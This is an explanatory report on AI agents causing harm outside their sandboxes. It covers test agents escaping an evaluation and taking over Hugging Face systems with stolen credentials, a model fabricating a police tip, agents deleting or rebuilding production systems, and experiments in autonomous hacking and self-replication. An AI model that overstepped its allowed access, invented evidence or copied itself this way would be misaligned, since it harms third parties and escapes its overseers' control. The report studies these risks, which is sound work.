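From there, the agents used stored credentials to extend their access. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands on a single part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of computers that work together). They ran code on 41 of the programs that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected keys to the company's internal network, cloud accounts and messaging platform.

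METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack. They spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's technical timeline. The timeline counts about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13 (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*), an average of nearly three a minute. Most of them failed, but an attacker that makes so many attempts can succeed even when each one is unlikely to work. If one action in 500 had given the agents new access, they would have gained it about 35 times.

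Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, but METR read the agents' reasoning and found that they were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. METR's explanation seems more likely, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution to steal. Its evidence is also more direct, though limited. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts.

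### When each company noticed

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | How the companies responded |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 to July 5 | Gained administrator access to OpenAI's package service and overloaded it | OpenAI investigated an alert on June 27 and let the test continue. On July 5 it found the break-in and took the service offline |
| July 8 to 10 | Reached the internet through the rebuilt service and took over the Modal customer's sandbox | No response |
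| July 11 to 13 | Worked inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access on July 13 |
| July 16 to 17 | No known activity at Hugging Face | Hugging Face made the intrusion public. OpenAI asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 to 21 | Gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research computers | OpenAI received an alert on July 19, recognised the link to Hugging Face on July 20 and made it public on July 21 |

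OpenAI had several early warnings. In May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed agents reaching the internet against the rules. After the alert on June 27, the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package service with tighter restrictions and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, but agents were online again the next day. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these warnings.

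Hugging Face did better, which its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits to a detection system that uses AI models to pick out real threats from everyday noise. The company then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it says such work usually takes.

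Even so, neither company could see the whole path. Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. OpenAI had records of the agents but had not connected them to the attack, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI's investigators did not find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files until July 20, nine days after the agents got in and a week after Hugging Face cut off their access. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack.

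This delay arose partly because the agent's actions crossed between organisations. When an agent deletes its own operator's database, the operator suffers the damage and also holds the agent's records, so it can match them within minutes. Here, one company suffered the damage, another held most of the records, and the agent's actions had passed through a Modal customer's sandbox.

### What the agents took and what they left alone

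According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the test. The agents also read some records of search queries. Hugging Face found no changes to the public models, datasets or applications on its platform, and its checks of the software it publishes found no problems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or on its products.

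Most of the known harm was the work and expense of responding to the attack. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. OpenAI began rebuilding a research cluster and shut down the research model. Forlini reports that the agents got into four accounts on four public services in all, but that OpenAI had found nothing else on the scale of the attack on Hugging Face.

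A single break-in can expose many passwords, keys and other secrets. On July 19, agents that had got into OpenAI's research computers used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says these actions played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended by then.

### Unintended actions on public websites

Agents can also reach other organisations without breaking out of anything. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company attributed this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet.

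The best-known case in Anthropic's second disclosure, made on October 9, involved no hacking. On July 18, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, visit randomly selected web pages, make up example tasks and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model submitted one. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area at the time who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

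According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, Anthropic had barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, entering personal data or sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms. A person would probably understand without being told that they shouldn't invent evidence in a murder case. Because nobody can list every form on the internet, a list of forbidden actions is a weak safeguard for an agent that doesn't reliably make such inferences.

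The tip did almost no harm. The police system marked it as spam, and nobody passed it on to detectives. Anthropic told the police about it on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the model sent the tip, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The delay is more worrying than the tip, because a false statement among many true ones is harder to notice than a missing database. It can go unnoticed for months, as the wrong test results in Sheffield did in 2000.

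Anthropic's report also describes models that exploited software flaws on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that its owners charged for. The company has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

One false tip is a nuisance, but the form used to submit it would accept thousands. Stein warns that agents that can use a browser or phone could flood government websites or emergency lines built for people. He also says such dangers are still mostly theoretical.

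### A test on a hardened company network

The attack on Hugging Face depended partly on other people's carelessness, such as credentials left in public and an application without a password. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on December 1, 2026, examines whether an agent could get through a more carefully secured network, using a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its builders worked out likely threats in advance, reviewed the design for security and did not deliberately leave a way in.

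GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, without human help. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time.

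Abilities have grown quickly. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an easier, 32-step simulated network. It succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

Zero Energy was easier than a real network because the institute had turned off the models' cybersecurity safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore doesn't mean that someone could expect the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a company's network. The lack of defenders matters a good deal, since Hugging Face's detection system ended the agents' access there. But the setup error can hardly explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security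 Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their resilience now.

The test also doesn't show whether the models would attack a network uninvited, because the institute wanted them to attack this one. The Hugging Face incident is better evidence on that point, because nobody had asked the agents to leave their sandboxes. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway, largely to help the other agents.

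### Why the harm was small

The agents at Hugging Face could reach far more than they damaged, and people draw opposite lessons from this. OpenAI emphasises the reach, describing the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation and warning organisations to expect deliberate attacks of this kind soon. Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's account, emphasises the restraint. Forlini reports that he told readers the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

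Restraint explains much of the outcome. The agents were trying to get information about a test, and deleting things would not have helped them get it. But this is weak protection, because it depends entirely on the agents' goal. On July 13, they changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and opened a draft request to merge the change, which never reached the company's released software. An agent whose goal required altering that software would have started with the same access.

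Such an agent might still have failed. To alter software that customers use, it would have had to get the change past reviewers and automatic checks. Deletions would have attracted attention much sooner than quiet reading did, and backups would have limited the loss. The likely harm from an agent with a destructive goal therefore lies somewhere between what happened and damage to everything the agents could access.

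The models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, so the attack could continue only while OpenAI kept running them. A program that copied itself to other machines would not have had this limit. Many of the agents' runs ended around the start of July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

Agents can also cause damage without intending to. Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. One difference is that the worm spread to any machine it could enter, while most of the agents concentrated on one company. But the outage at OpenAI on July 4 closely resembled the worm's overloading of computers in 1988. The agents needed the package service and had no apparent interest in shutting it down, but they used it so heavily that it stopped working. If a hospital or a payment company had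 relied on that service, it would have lost access too.

A stronger reason for reassurance is that the conditions were unusual, because the agents were working on hacking tasks, some of them impossible, with reduced safeguards. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT can cut the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during the test by more than a factor of 100. If 700 agents attack under test conditions, a hundredfold drop would leave seven. Those seven might achieve far less than a hundredth of what 700 did, since METR found that the group reached milestones that similar agents would probably not have reached alone. But companies run far more agents in ordinary use than OpenAI ran in this test, so even a very low rate of break-ins could produce many incidents.

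Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, looked for evidence from ordinary use by searching the social network X for posts sharing screenshots or transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. They looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users did not intend, and for related behaviour such as ignoring direct instructions. AI models screened about 3.4 million posts and scored the most relevant ones from 0 to 9 by how convincing the evidence was. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that scored at least 5. The matplotlib case had the highest score, 8, and none of the incidents was catastrophic.

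The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts reporting possible scheming rose only 1.7-fold. The researchers infer that increased discussion of the subject does not fully explain the rise in incidents. That seems right, but they had no figures for how many agents were in use, and Stein's download numbers suggest that agent use was also growing very fast. Agents may therefore have misbehaved no more often per task than before. The sample also depends on what people choose to post, and a few of the screenshots may be fake.

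In some of the study's cases, coding agents worked around safeguards meant to stop them from deleting files, and their users lost important work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that the same behaviour could be catastrophic if an agent had a role in the military or critical infrastructure. They did not test this, and operators of such systems may well supervise agents more closely than someone coding at home does. But the argument fits Stein's point about tools, and it means that incident counts are a poor guide to future losses without information about what the agents can access. If more agents could make payments or run hospital systems, the damage would grow even if the number of incidents stayed the same.

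## How damage spreads from machine to machine

Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, a program that copies itself from machine to machine can keep running after its operator switches off the original, and each copy can make more copies. The damage depends mostly on how fast the copies multiply, how many machines they can enter, and what they do there.

### The mathematics of spread

Let I be the number of infected machines and r the number of others that each one infects per hour. Together, the infected machines add rI new infections per hour, or

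dI/dt = rI

where dI/dt is the rate at which I changes over time t. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69/r (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). If each machine infects 0.58 others per hour, the number of infected machines doubles every 1.2 hours.

This can't last, because the worm runs out of machines. Let N be the number of machines it is able to infect. A worm that picks targets at random increasingly hits machines that already have a copy, so only a share 1 − I/N of its hits produce new infections. That gives the logistic equation:

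dI/dt = rI(1 − I/N)

While I is small, growth is almost exponential. Once the worm has infected half the machines, each copy produces new infections at half its original rate. At 90%, the rate is a tenth of the original. A graph of I over time looks like a stretched S.

*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) fitted this equation to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. In the fit, each infected server initially infected about 1.8 others per hour. That implies a doubling time of 23 minutes, although *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives 37 minutes. Code Red switched itself off at midnight GMT and came back on August 1, when the rate was only 0.7 per hour. The program had not changed, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that people had repaired more than half of the vulnerable servers. Patching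 therefore reduces the number of machines a worm can infect and also slows its spread, because a worm that searches at random takes longer to find a vulnerable machine.

The equation assumes, not quite accurately, that every machine can reach every other and that nobody patches or cleans anything during the outbreak. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, studied 15 recordings of the WannaCry worm spreading through a small virtual network. They got a better fit from a model in which infected machines sometimes go dormant for a while and eventually recover for good. In any model with recovery, the worm dies out if people clean the average infected machine before it has infected one other. At a doubling time of 1.2 hours, they would have to clean the average machine within about 1.7 hours of its infection.

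### Slammer

The Slammer worm, which hit cash machines and emergency dispatchers in January 2003, is still the usual example of how fast an infection can spread. It used a flaw in Microsoft database software for which the company had released a patch the previous summer. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. But Slammer took up to ten minutes to infect 90% of the vulnerable machines because its copies used up the network capacity they needed to spread, a kind of limit that the logistic equation leaves out.

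Slammer spread fast because the whole worm fitted into one 404-byte message, about as long as a few sentences of plain text. An infected machine could send thousands of these per second without waiting for replies.

The Slammer worm carried no destructive code. Most of the disruption, including cancelled flights, came from the traffic that infected machines produced. Many sites began to block this traffic within an hour. Moore and colleagues found that the blocking relieved the congestion but did not limit the number of infections, because Slammer had already reached almost every machine it could infect. They add that if the worm had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

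### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two large worms of 2017 did more lasting damage because they made data unusable. One of them, WannaCry, came from North Korea and appeared on May 12. It encrypted files for ransom and infected about 230,000 machines in roughly seven hours.

WannaCry stopped mainly because its makers had left a kill switch in it. Before encrypting anything, the program checked whether a certain nonsensical web address existed, and quit if it did. Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry seems to know why the check was there. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, noticed the address and registered it for a small fee. The damage then slowed sharply, although some machines behind firewalls couldn't reach the address and still lost their files. The security company Kryptos Logic claimed that the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections.

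NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine, followed on June 27. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It had no equivalent kill switch. Unlike WannaCry, it spread within organisations' networks rather than across the open internet. It did most of its damage within a day and stopped spreading once it had infected the machines it could reach. Ukraine's postal service lost 70% of its computers, even though staff tried to shut them down when they noticed the attack. The usual figure of about 660,000 infections worldwide is uncertain because it is extrapolated from one anonymous expert's estimate for Ukraine.

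The Danish shipping company Maersk was not a target of NotPetya. According to Halstead and Righetti, the malware got into Maersk's network because one computer in its Ukrainian business had a local accounting program, M.E.Doc, installed. It then wiped nearly all of the company's data, including almost every copy of the records that determine who can log in to which systems. One copy survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline shortly before the attack.

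In January 2018, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. Shipping volumes fell by only about 20% in that time, because people did much of the work by hand. The company put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. Recovery would have taken much longer if a power outage in Ghana had not disconnected one of the company's domain controllers before NotPetya could reach it.

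### What the 2017 worms cost

In a study of worms from GovAI, an AI policy research institute, Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya cost about $10 billion and WannaCry $1 billion to $4 billion. Their main evidence on NotPetya is a study by Crosignani and co-authors, who added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight infected companies outside Ukraine. Crosignani's team then compared firms that did business with those companies to similar firms that didn't, and found a further $7.3 billion in lost revenue. About four-fifths of the combined estimated loss therefore fell on firms that depended on an infected company.

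This total could be too high, because competitors probably picked up some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and every company in Ukraine. A cruder calculation, which starts from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide.

The WannaCry range is even weaker. Its upper end assumes that each infection cost about $17,000, the same as a NotPetya infection. Its lower end is extrapolated from the cost to the English health service, for which published estimates range from £6 million to £92 million.

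### A worst-case WannaCry

Halstead and Righetti also consider how bad WannaCry could have been with no kill switch and no patch for the flaw it used. They start from 230,000 infected machines after seven hours, a doubling time of 1.2 hours, and about 400 million PCs running versions of Windows that the worm could enter. Going from 230,000 to 400 million takes just under 11 doublings, or about 13 more hours. The logistic equation gives the same results early on and very different ones later:

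| Hours after the first seven | Infected machines, exponential growth | Infected machines, logistic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 230,000 | 230,000 |
| 4 | 2.3 million | 2.3 million |
| 8 | 23 million | 22 million |
| 12 | 236 million | 148 million |
| 13 | All 400 million | 205 million |
| 17 | All 400 million | 366 million |

If a worm starts from a small share of its potential victims and spreads logistically, it has infected only about half of them by the time exponential growth would have reached them all. This slowdown delays the outcome by only some hours, so it helps little unless people use the time.

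The doubling time of 1.2 hours is also less certain than it looks. Halstead and Righetti cite Chernikova and colleagues as evidence that WannaCry grew exponentially, but that study covers spread within one local network, not across the internet. At that doubling time, WannaCry would have had to start from about 4,000 machines to reach 230,000 in seven hours. If it started from one machine and grew at a steady rate, it doubled about every 24 minutes and, unchecked, would have reached all 400 million in a little over four more hours.

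If 230,000 infections cost $2 billion, the exponential model implies a loss of $3.9 trillion after 13 hours. Halstead and Righetti reject this figure because defenders would have had time to disconnect and patch machines in a longer attack, especially once growth slowed. They also doubt that losses rise in proportion to infections. A company that has lost 10% of its computers may already have stopped work, so losing the other 90% costs it much less. Engineers who have worked out how to clean one million machines can also use the same method on the next hundred million.

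They tried two other shortcuts. If NotPetya had cost the whole world the 0.5% of GDP that it reportedly cost Ukraine, the loss would have been $408 billion. If it had destroyed 5% of the world's roughly 2 billion computers, as an official said it did in Ukraine, replacing those 100 million machines at $500 each would have cost $50 billion, not counting any lost business. (Halstead and Righetti give $25 billion, which doesn't match their own inputs.)

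In 2019, the insurer Lloyd's estimated that an extreme worm would cause total losses of $85 billion to $193 billion, depending on the scenario. In the mildest scenario, which is the closest to WannaCry, the worm encrypts about 30 million computers at a cost of $2,800 each. The total is lower than the $3.9 trillion mostly because the number of machines is about 15 times smaller, though the cost per machine is also about three times smaller.

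However, 30 million may be too few, because the Lloyd's worm arrives by email and needs someone to open a file, which WannaCry did not. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a worst-case version of WannaCry in 2017 would have caused damage on the order of $100 billion, a figure they reached by judging between unreliable methods. For a worm released today, they use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, because Windows 10 and later security software would block or detect much of what worked in 2017.

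### What changes if the worm is an AI

A misbehaving AI could write and release an ordinary worm, on purpose or through a mistake like Morris's. The worm would not have to contain the AI, so it would behave much like past worms written by people and could spread as fast as Slammer. An AI model that copied itself would spread quite differently.

WannaCry and NotPetya depended on specific flaws, so anyone who had installed the right patch was largely safe from infection over the internet. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine. They set up an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and smart devices, gave them all common security weaknesses, and released the worm 15 times. In seven days, the worm on average took control of 23 machines and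 copied itself to 20 of them, or 62% of the network. It also exploited three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended, by reading the published warnings about them.

In the logistic equation, adapting to each target raises N, because the worm can enter any machine with a weakness it can find. Patching one flaw then protects a machine only if it has no others. Scientific American quotes the researchers calling the risk "enormous" because almost every part of modern life, from drinking water to the financial system, depends on networked computers. Their experiment supports the claim about adaptation but gives little support to the one about scale, because they planted the weaknesses and did not design the worm to hide from defenders.

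The growth rate r, however, is much lower. Going from one machine to about 21 in a week is a little over four doublings, or one every day and a half. Growth was slow partly because the network was small and the worm soon had few machines left to try. But much of the slowness is probably inherent, because an AI model has to reason about each target and needs far more computing power than a simple worm. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a model in most of its tests that takes up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times as much as Slammer. The model runs on servers with powerful graphics processors (GPUs), which few servers reachable over the internet have.

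Guan and colleagues partly got around this limit. Their worm ran its model on the infected machines that had GPUs, and copies on weaker machines sent their queries to those machines. This let the worm infect simple devices, but the copies on them depended on a small number of machines that defenders could look for.

A worm could instead send its questions to a model hosted by a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. It could then run on almost any machine, but the company could stop every copy by closing the accounts. No company can shut off an open-weight model this way, because anyone can download it. The distinction also affects whether a misbehaving AI can copy itself. A hosted model normally has no access to its own weights, so it would have to steal them first or spread a different model.

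### Tests of self-copying

The main early test of self-replication was RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025. It split this into four parts: obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on another computer, and staying there. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed more than half of the tasks in 15 of the 20 task groups, where completing a task meant succeeding at least once in ten tries. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models did well at obtaining computing power and less consistently at the rest. RepliBench scored each skill separately, so it could not show whether a model would complete the whole sequence.

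In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested AI agents by telling them to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there. The Claude and GPT models copied an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, because they couldn't copy themselves.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
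| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These figures leave out runs in which the model refused. With refusals included, Opus 4.6 falls to 73% and GPT-5.4 to 15%.

The open-weight models did copy themselves. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs, and Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33%, though it is less than a quarter of the size. In one demonstration, the smaller model spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

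Most attempts failed, so a time of less than an hour per copy doesn't show that these agents would spread faster than WannaCry. When Air and colleagues started from copies that earlier agents had set up, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. If each attempt took an hour, 6% succeeded, and every copy always had another suitable server to attack, the number of copies would double about every 12 hours.

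Finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, as Air and colleagues concede. They gave the agents each target's address, and each target had one easily exploited flaw, no defences and a password stored where an intruder could find it. These conditions made breaking in the easier part, and Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 of its runs but got a copy working in only two. Real servers are harder to enter, but this is less of an obstacle than it was in May, because GPT-6.2 Astra has now broken into the AI Security Institute's hardened test network.

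The need for GPUs may be weakening too. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with cheap household electronics such as Android TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman got a small model to set up a working AI model on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of this size could do many of the steps in copying themselves but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to catch up by the end of 2026.

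They also expect such a program to spread slowly, taking days to double. Going from one device to a million takes 20 doublings, or two months at three days each. The same growth would take one day at WannaCry's estimated rate and three minutes at Slammer's. But the program could be much harder to shut down, because it would have no central point to switch off and few people check what their television box is running.

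Critics object that these experiments don't show self-replication because the model in control ran on a separate computer, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The researchers had also removed some security steps, according to *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle. The objection seems right about what Anthropic has demonstrated so far, but it is less persuasive against the forecast, which depends on small models improving as quickly as they have before.

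Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, they rate the evidence that AI systems can replicate autonomously as "speculative", the lowest grade on their scale. The grade describes the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the danger, and it is based on two conflicting studies of systems from mid-2025 or earlier. The 2026 results have made it out of date on whether models can copy themselves in a laboratory. Their criticism that artificial tests are a poor guide to real deployments still applies.

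The evidence is mixed on whether an AI would copy itself without being told to. Air and colleagues instructed their agents to replicate. They note that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests up to 2025, even as success rates rose from 5% to 60%. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and co-authors in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they controlled a cluster of computers and were under operational pressure. Even an agent that was only trying to do its job, not to escape, could start more copies than its operators wanted and overload the machines, much as Morris's worm did.

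## What happens when many organisations share one provider or one AI model

A failure at a shared provider affects all its customers at once because they all rely on the part that broke, whereas a worm has to enter each machine separately. These common-mode failures can matter a great deal even if they are rare, because sharing a provider makes customers more likely to fail at the same time, even when the average number of failures stays the same.

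### How sharing changes the odds

Suppose each of a hundred firms has a 1% chance of losing its computer systems in a given year. If every firm runs its own systems and they fail independently, an average of 100 × 0.01, or one firm, loses its systems each year. In 37% of years, no firm does. Five or more firms lose their systems in the same year only about once in 300 years, and the chance that all hundred do is 0.01 to the power of 100, which is practically zero.

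Now suppose all hundred organisations rent their systems from one provider that has the same 1% chance of failing each year. The expected number of failures is still one a year, but in 99 years out of 100 none of them fail, and in the other year all hundred fail. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically differ from the average, rises from about 1 to about 10.

Most real cases lie in between, because firms share some components and not others. If n firms each fail with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two firms' failures (0 if they are independent, 1 if they always coincide), then:

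standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ])

If a hundred firms each have a 1% chance of being affected, a correlation of only 0.1 between them raises the standard deviation of the number affected from about 1 to 3.3. Even a little sharing therefore makes that number much more variable when many firms do it.

This matters to society as a whole mainly when the harm from many failures isn't proportional to their number. A hundred failures may do more than a hundred times the harm of one, because customers of a failed firm can't turn to a competitor that has failed too. As an illustration, if harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the expected harm would be about 2 units a year with independent systems and 100 with the shared provider. But a shared provider may need to make only one repair to bring everyone back, which would reduce the harm.

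### Three outages at large providers

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to a file that its program uses to recognise attacks. According to the company's analysis, the file referred to 21 pieces of input, but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing one, it read memory it shouldn't have and crashed. Because the program runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed too. Tests had missed the mismatch because none of them required the program to read the 21st piece.

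CrowdStrike had sent the update to all its customers at once rather than in stages. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again on every restart, before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand.

The outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, on October 20, 2025 began when two copies of the same program conflicted. AWS runs several copies of this program to update the internet addresses that other computers use to find its services. One copy was running late and replaced a newer set of addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, with an outdated one. Another copy, which was clearing out old sets, then deleted the set that had just gone live. This left DynamoDB in northern Virginia without an address, so nothing could reach it, including other AWS services that keep their records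 there.

Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then the system that starts rented servers had a backlog it couldn't clear without help. The disruption lasted about 15 hours. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* lists Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo among the services this disruption affected.

Cloudflare, which relays traffic for about a fifth of all websites, had an outage on November 18, 2025. A change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to tell bots from people. Cloudflare sends a new copy of this file across its worldwide network every few minutes, and the program that reads it crashed when the file exceeded a fixed size limit. Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which another firm hosts, happened to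 go down at the same time.

| Outage | Reach | Duration | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 8.5 million Windows computers, under 1% of the total | Hours to days for most; about ten days until 99% were back | $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, leaving out Microsoft |
| AWS, October 2025 | More than 3,500 companies in over 60 countries | About 15 hours | $500 million to $650 million for US companies |
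| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Many of the sites that use it, including X and ChatGPT | About 3 hours for most traffic, under 6 in all | $250 million to $300 million |

The cost figures are rough, and they cover different groups of companies. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated the first two from models rather than from accounts, and the third is one Forrester analyst's estimate. Still, the CrowdStrike outage probably did cost more than the others, and much of the difference is because machines had to be repaired by hand. AWS and Cloudflare could fix their own systems centrally, so their customers mostly had to wait.

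In each of these outages, trusted automation made a harmful change to live systems using permissions it already had, with no intruder or AI agent involved. The figures are therefore a fair guide to how far a similar error by an AI agent could reach, but not to the harm from an agent that resisted repairs.

### How concentrated the cloud is

Amazon, Microsoft and Google together received 67% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group figures in Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. Microsoft's share was 20% (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Vs. Google Cloud Earnings Q2 2026 Face-Off*), which leaves 47% for Amazon and Google combined.

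The market grew from $143 billion in that quarter to $168 billion in the next. Amazon's third-quarter cloud revenue was $46 billion, according to Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026), or roughly 27% of the total. Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026) reports that Amazon's share had fallen by three percentage points in a year, Google's had risen by three, and Anthropic and SpaceX had entered the top ten for the first time. The market is moving toward a more even split among the leaders, but hardly toward many small providers.

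Market share is an imperfect measure of dependence. It can overstate dependence because a growing part of the spending it measures pays for training and running AI models, and a hospital can keep working when another organisation's training run stops. It also leaves out indirect dependence. A firm that has never dealt with Amazon may use payroll software from a company that does, and may find this out only when an outage stops its staff from being paid. The October 2025 outage began in one of AWS's regions, which are groups of data centres meant to operate separately, but it disrupted services worldwide because so many of them relied on that region for at least one function.

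### When an AI agent caused an outage at a cloud provider

In December 2025, AWS had a 13-hour outage that involved an AI agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system that customers use. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

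Employees also described a second incident, involving another Amazon tool called Q Developer. They said AWS treated the tools as extensions of the engineers who used them and gave them the same permissions. They also said that in both cases the changes went ahead without anyone else having to approve them, although such approval is normally required. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

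Amazon blames user error. It says that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. It also says the involvement of an AI tool was a coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. Amazon disputes the second incident too. It first told the Financial Times that the incident had not affected a service for AWS customers. Later, in a statement published by Engadget, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

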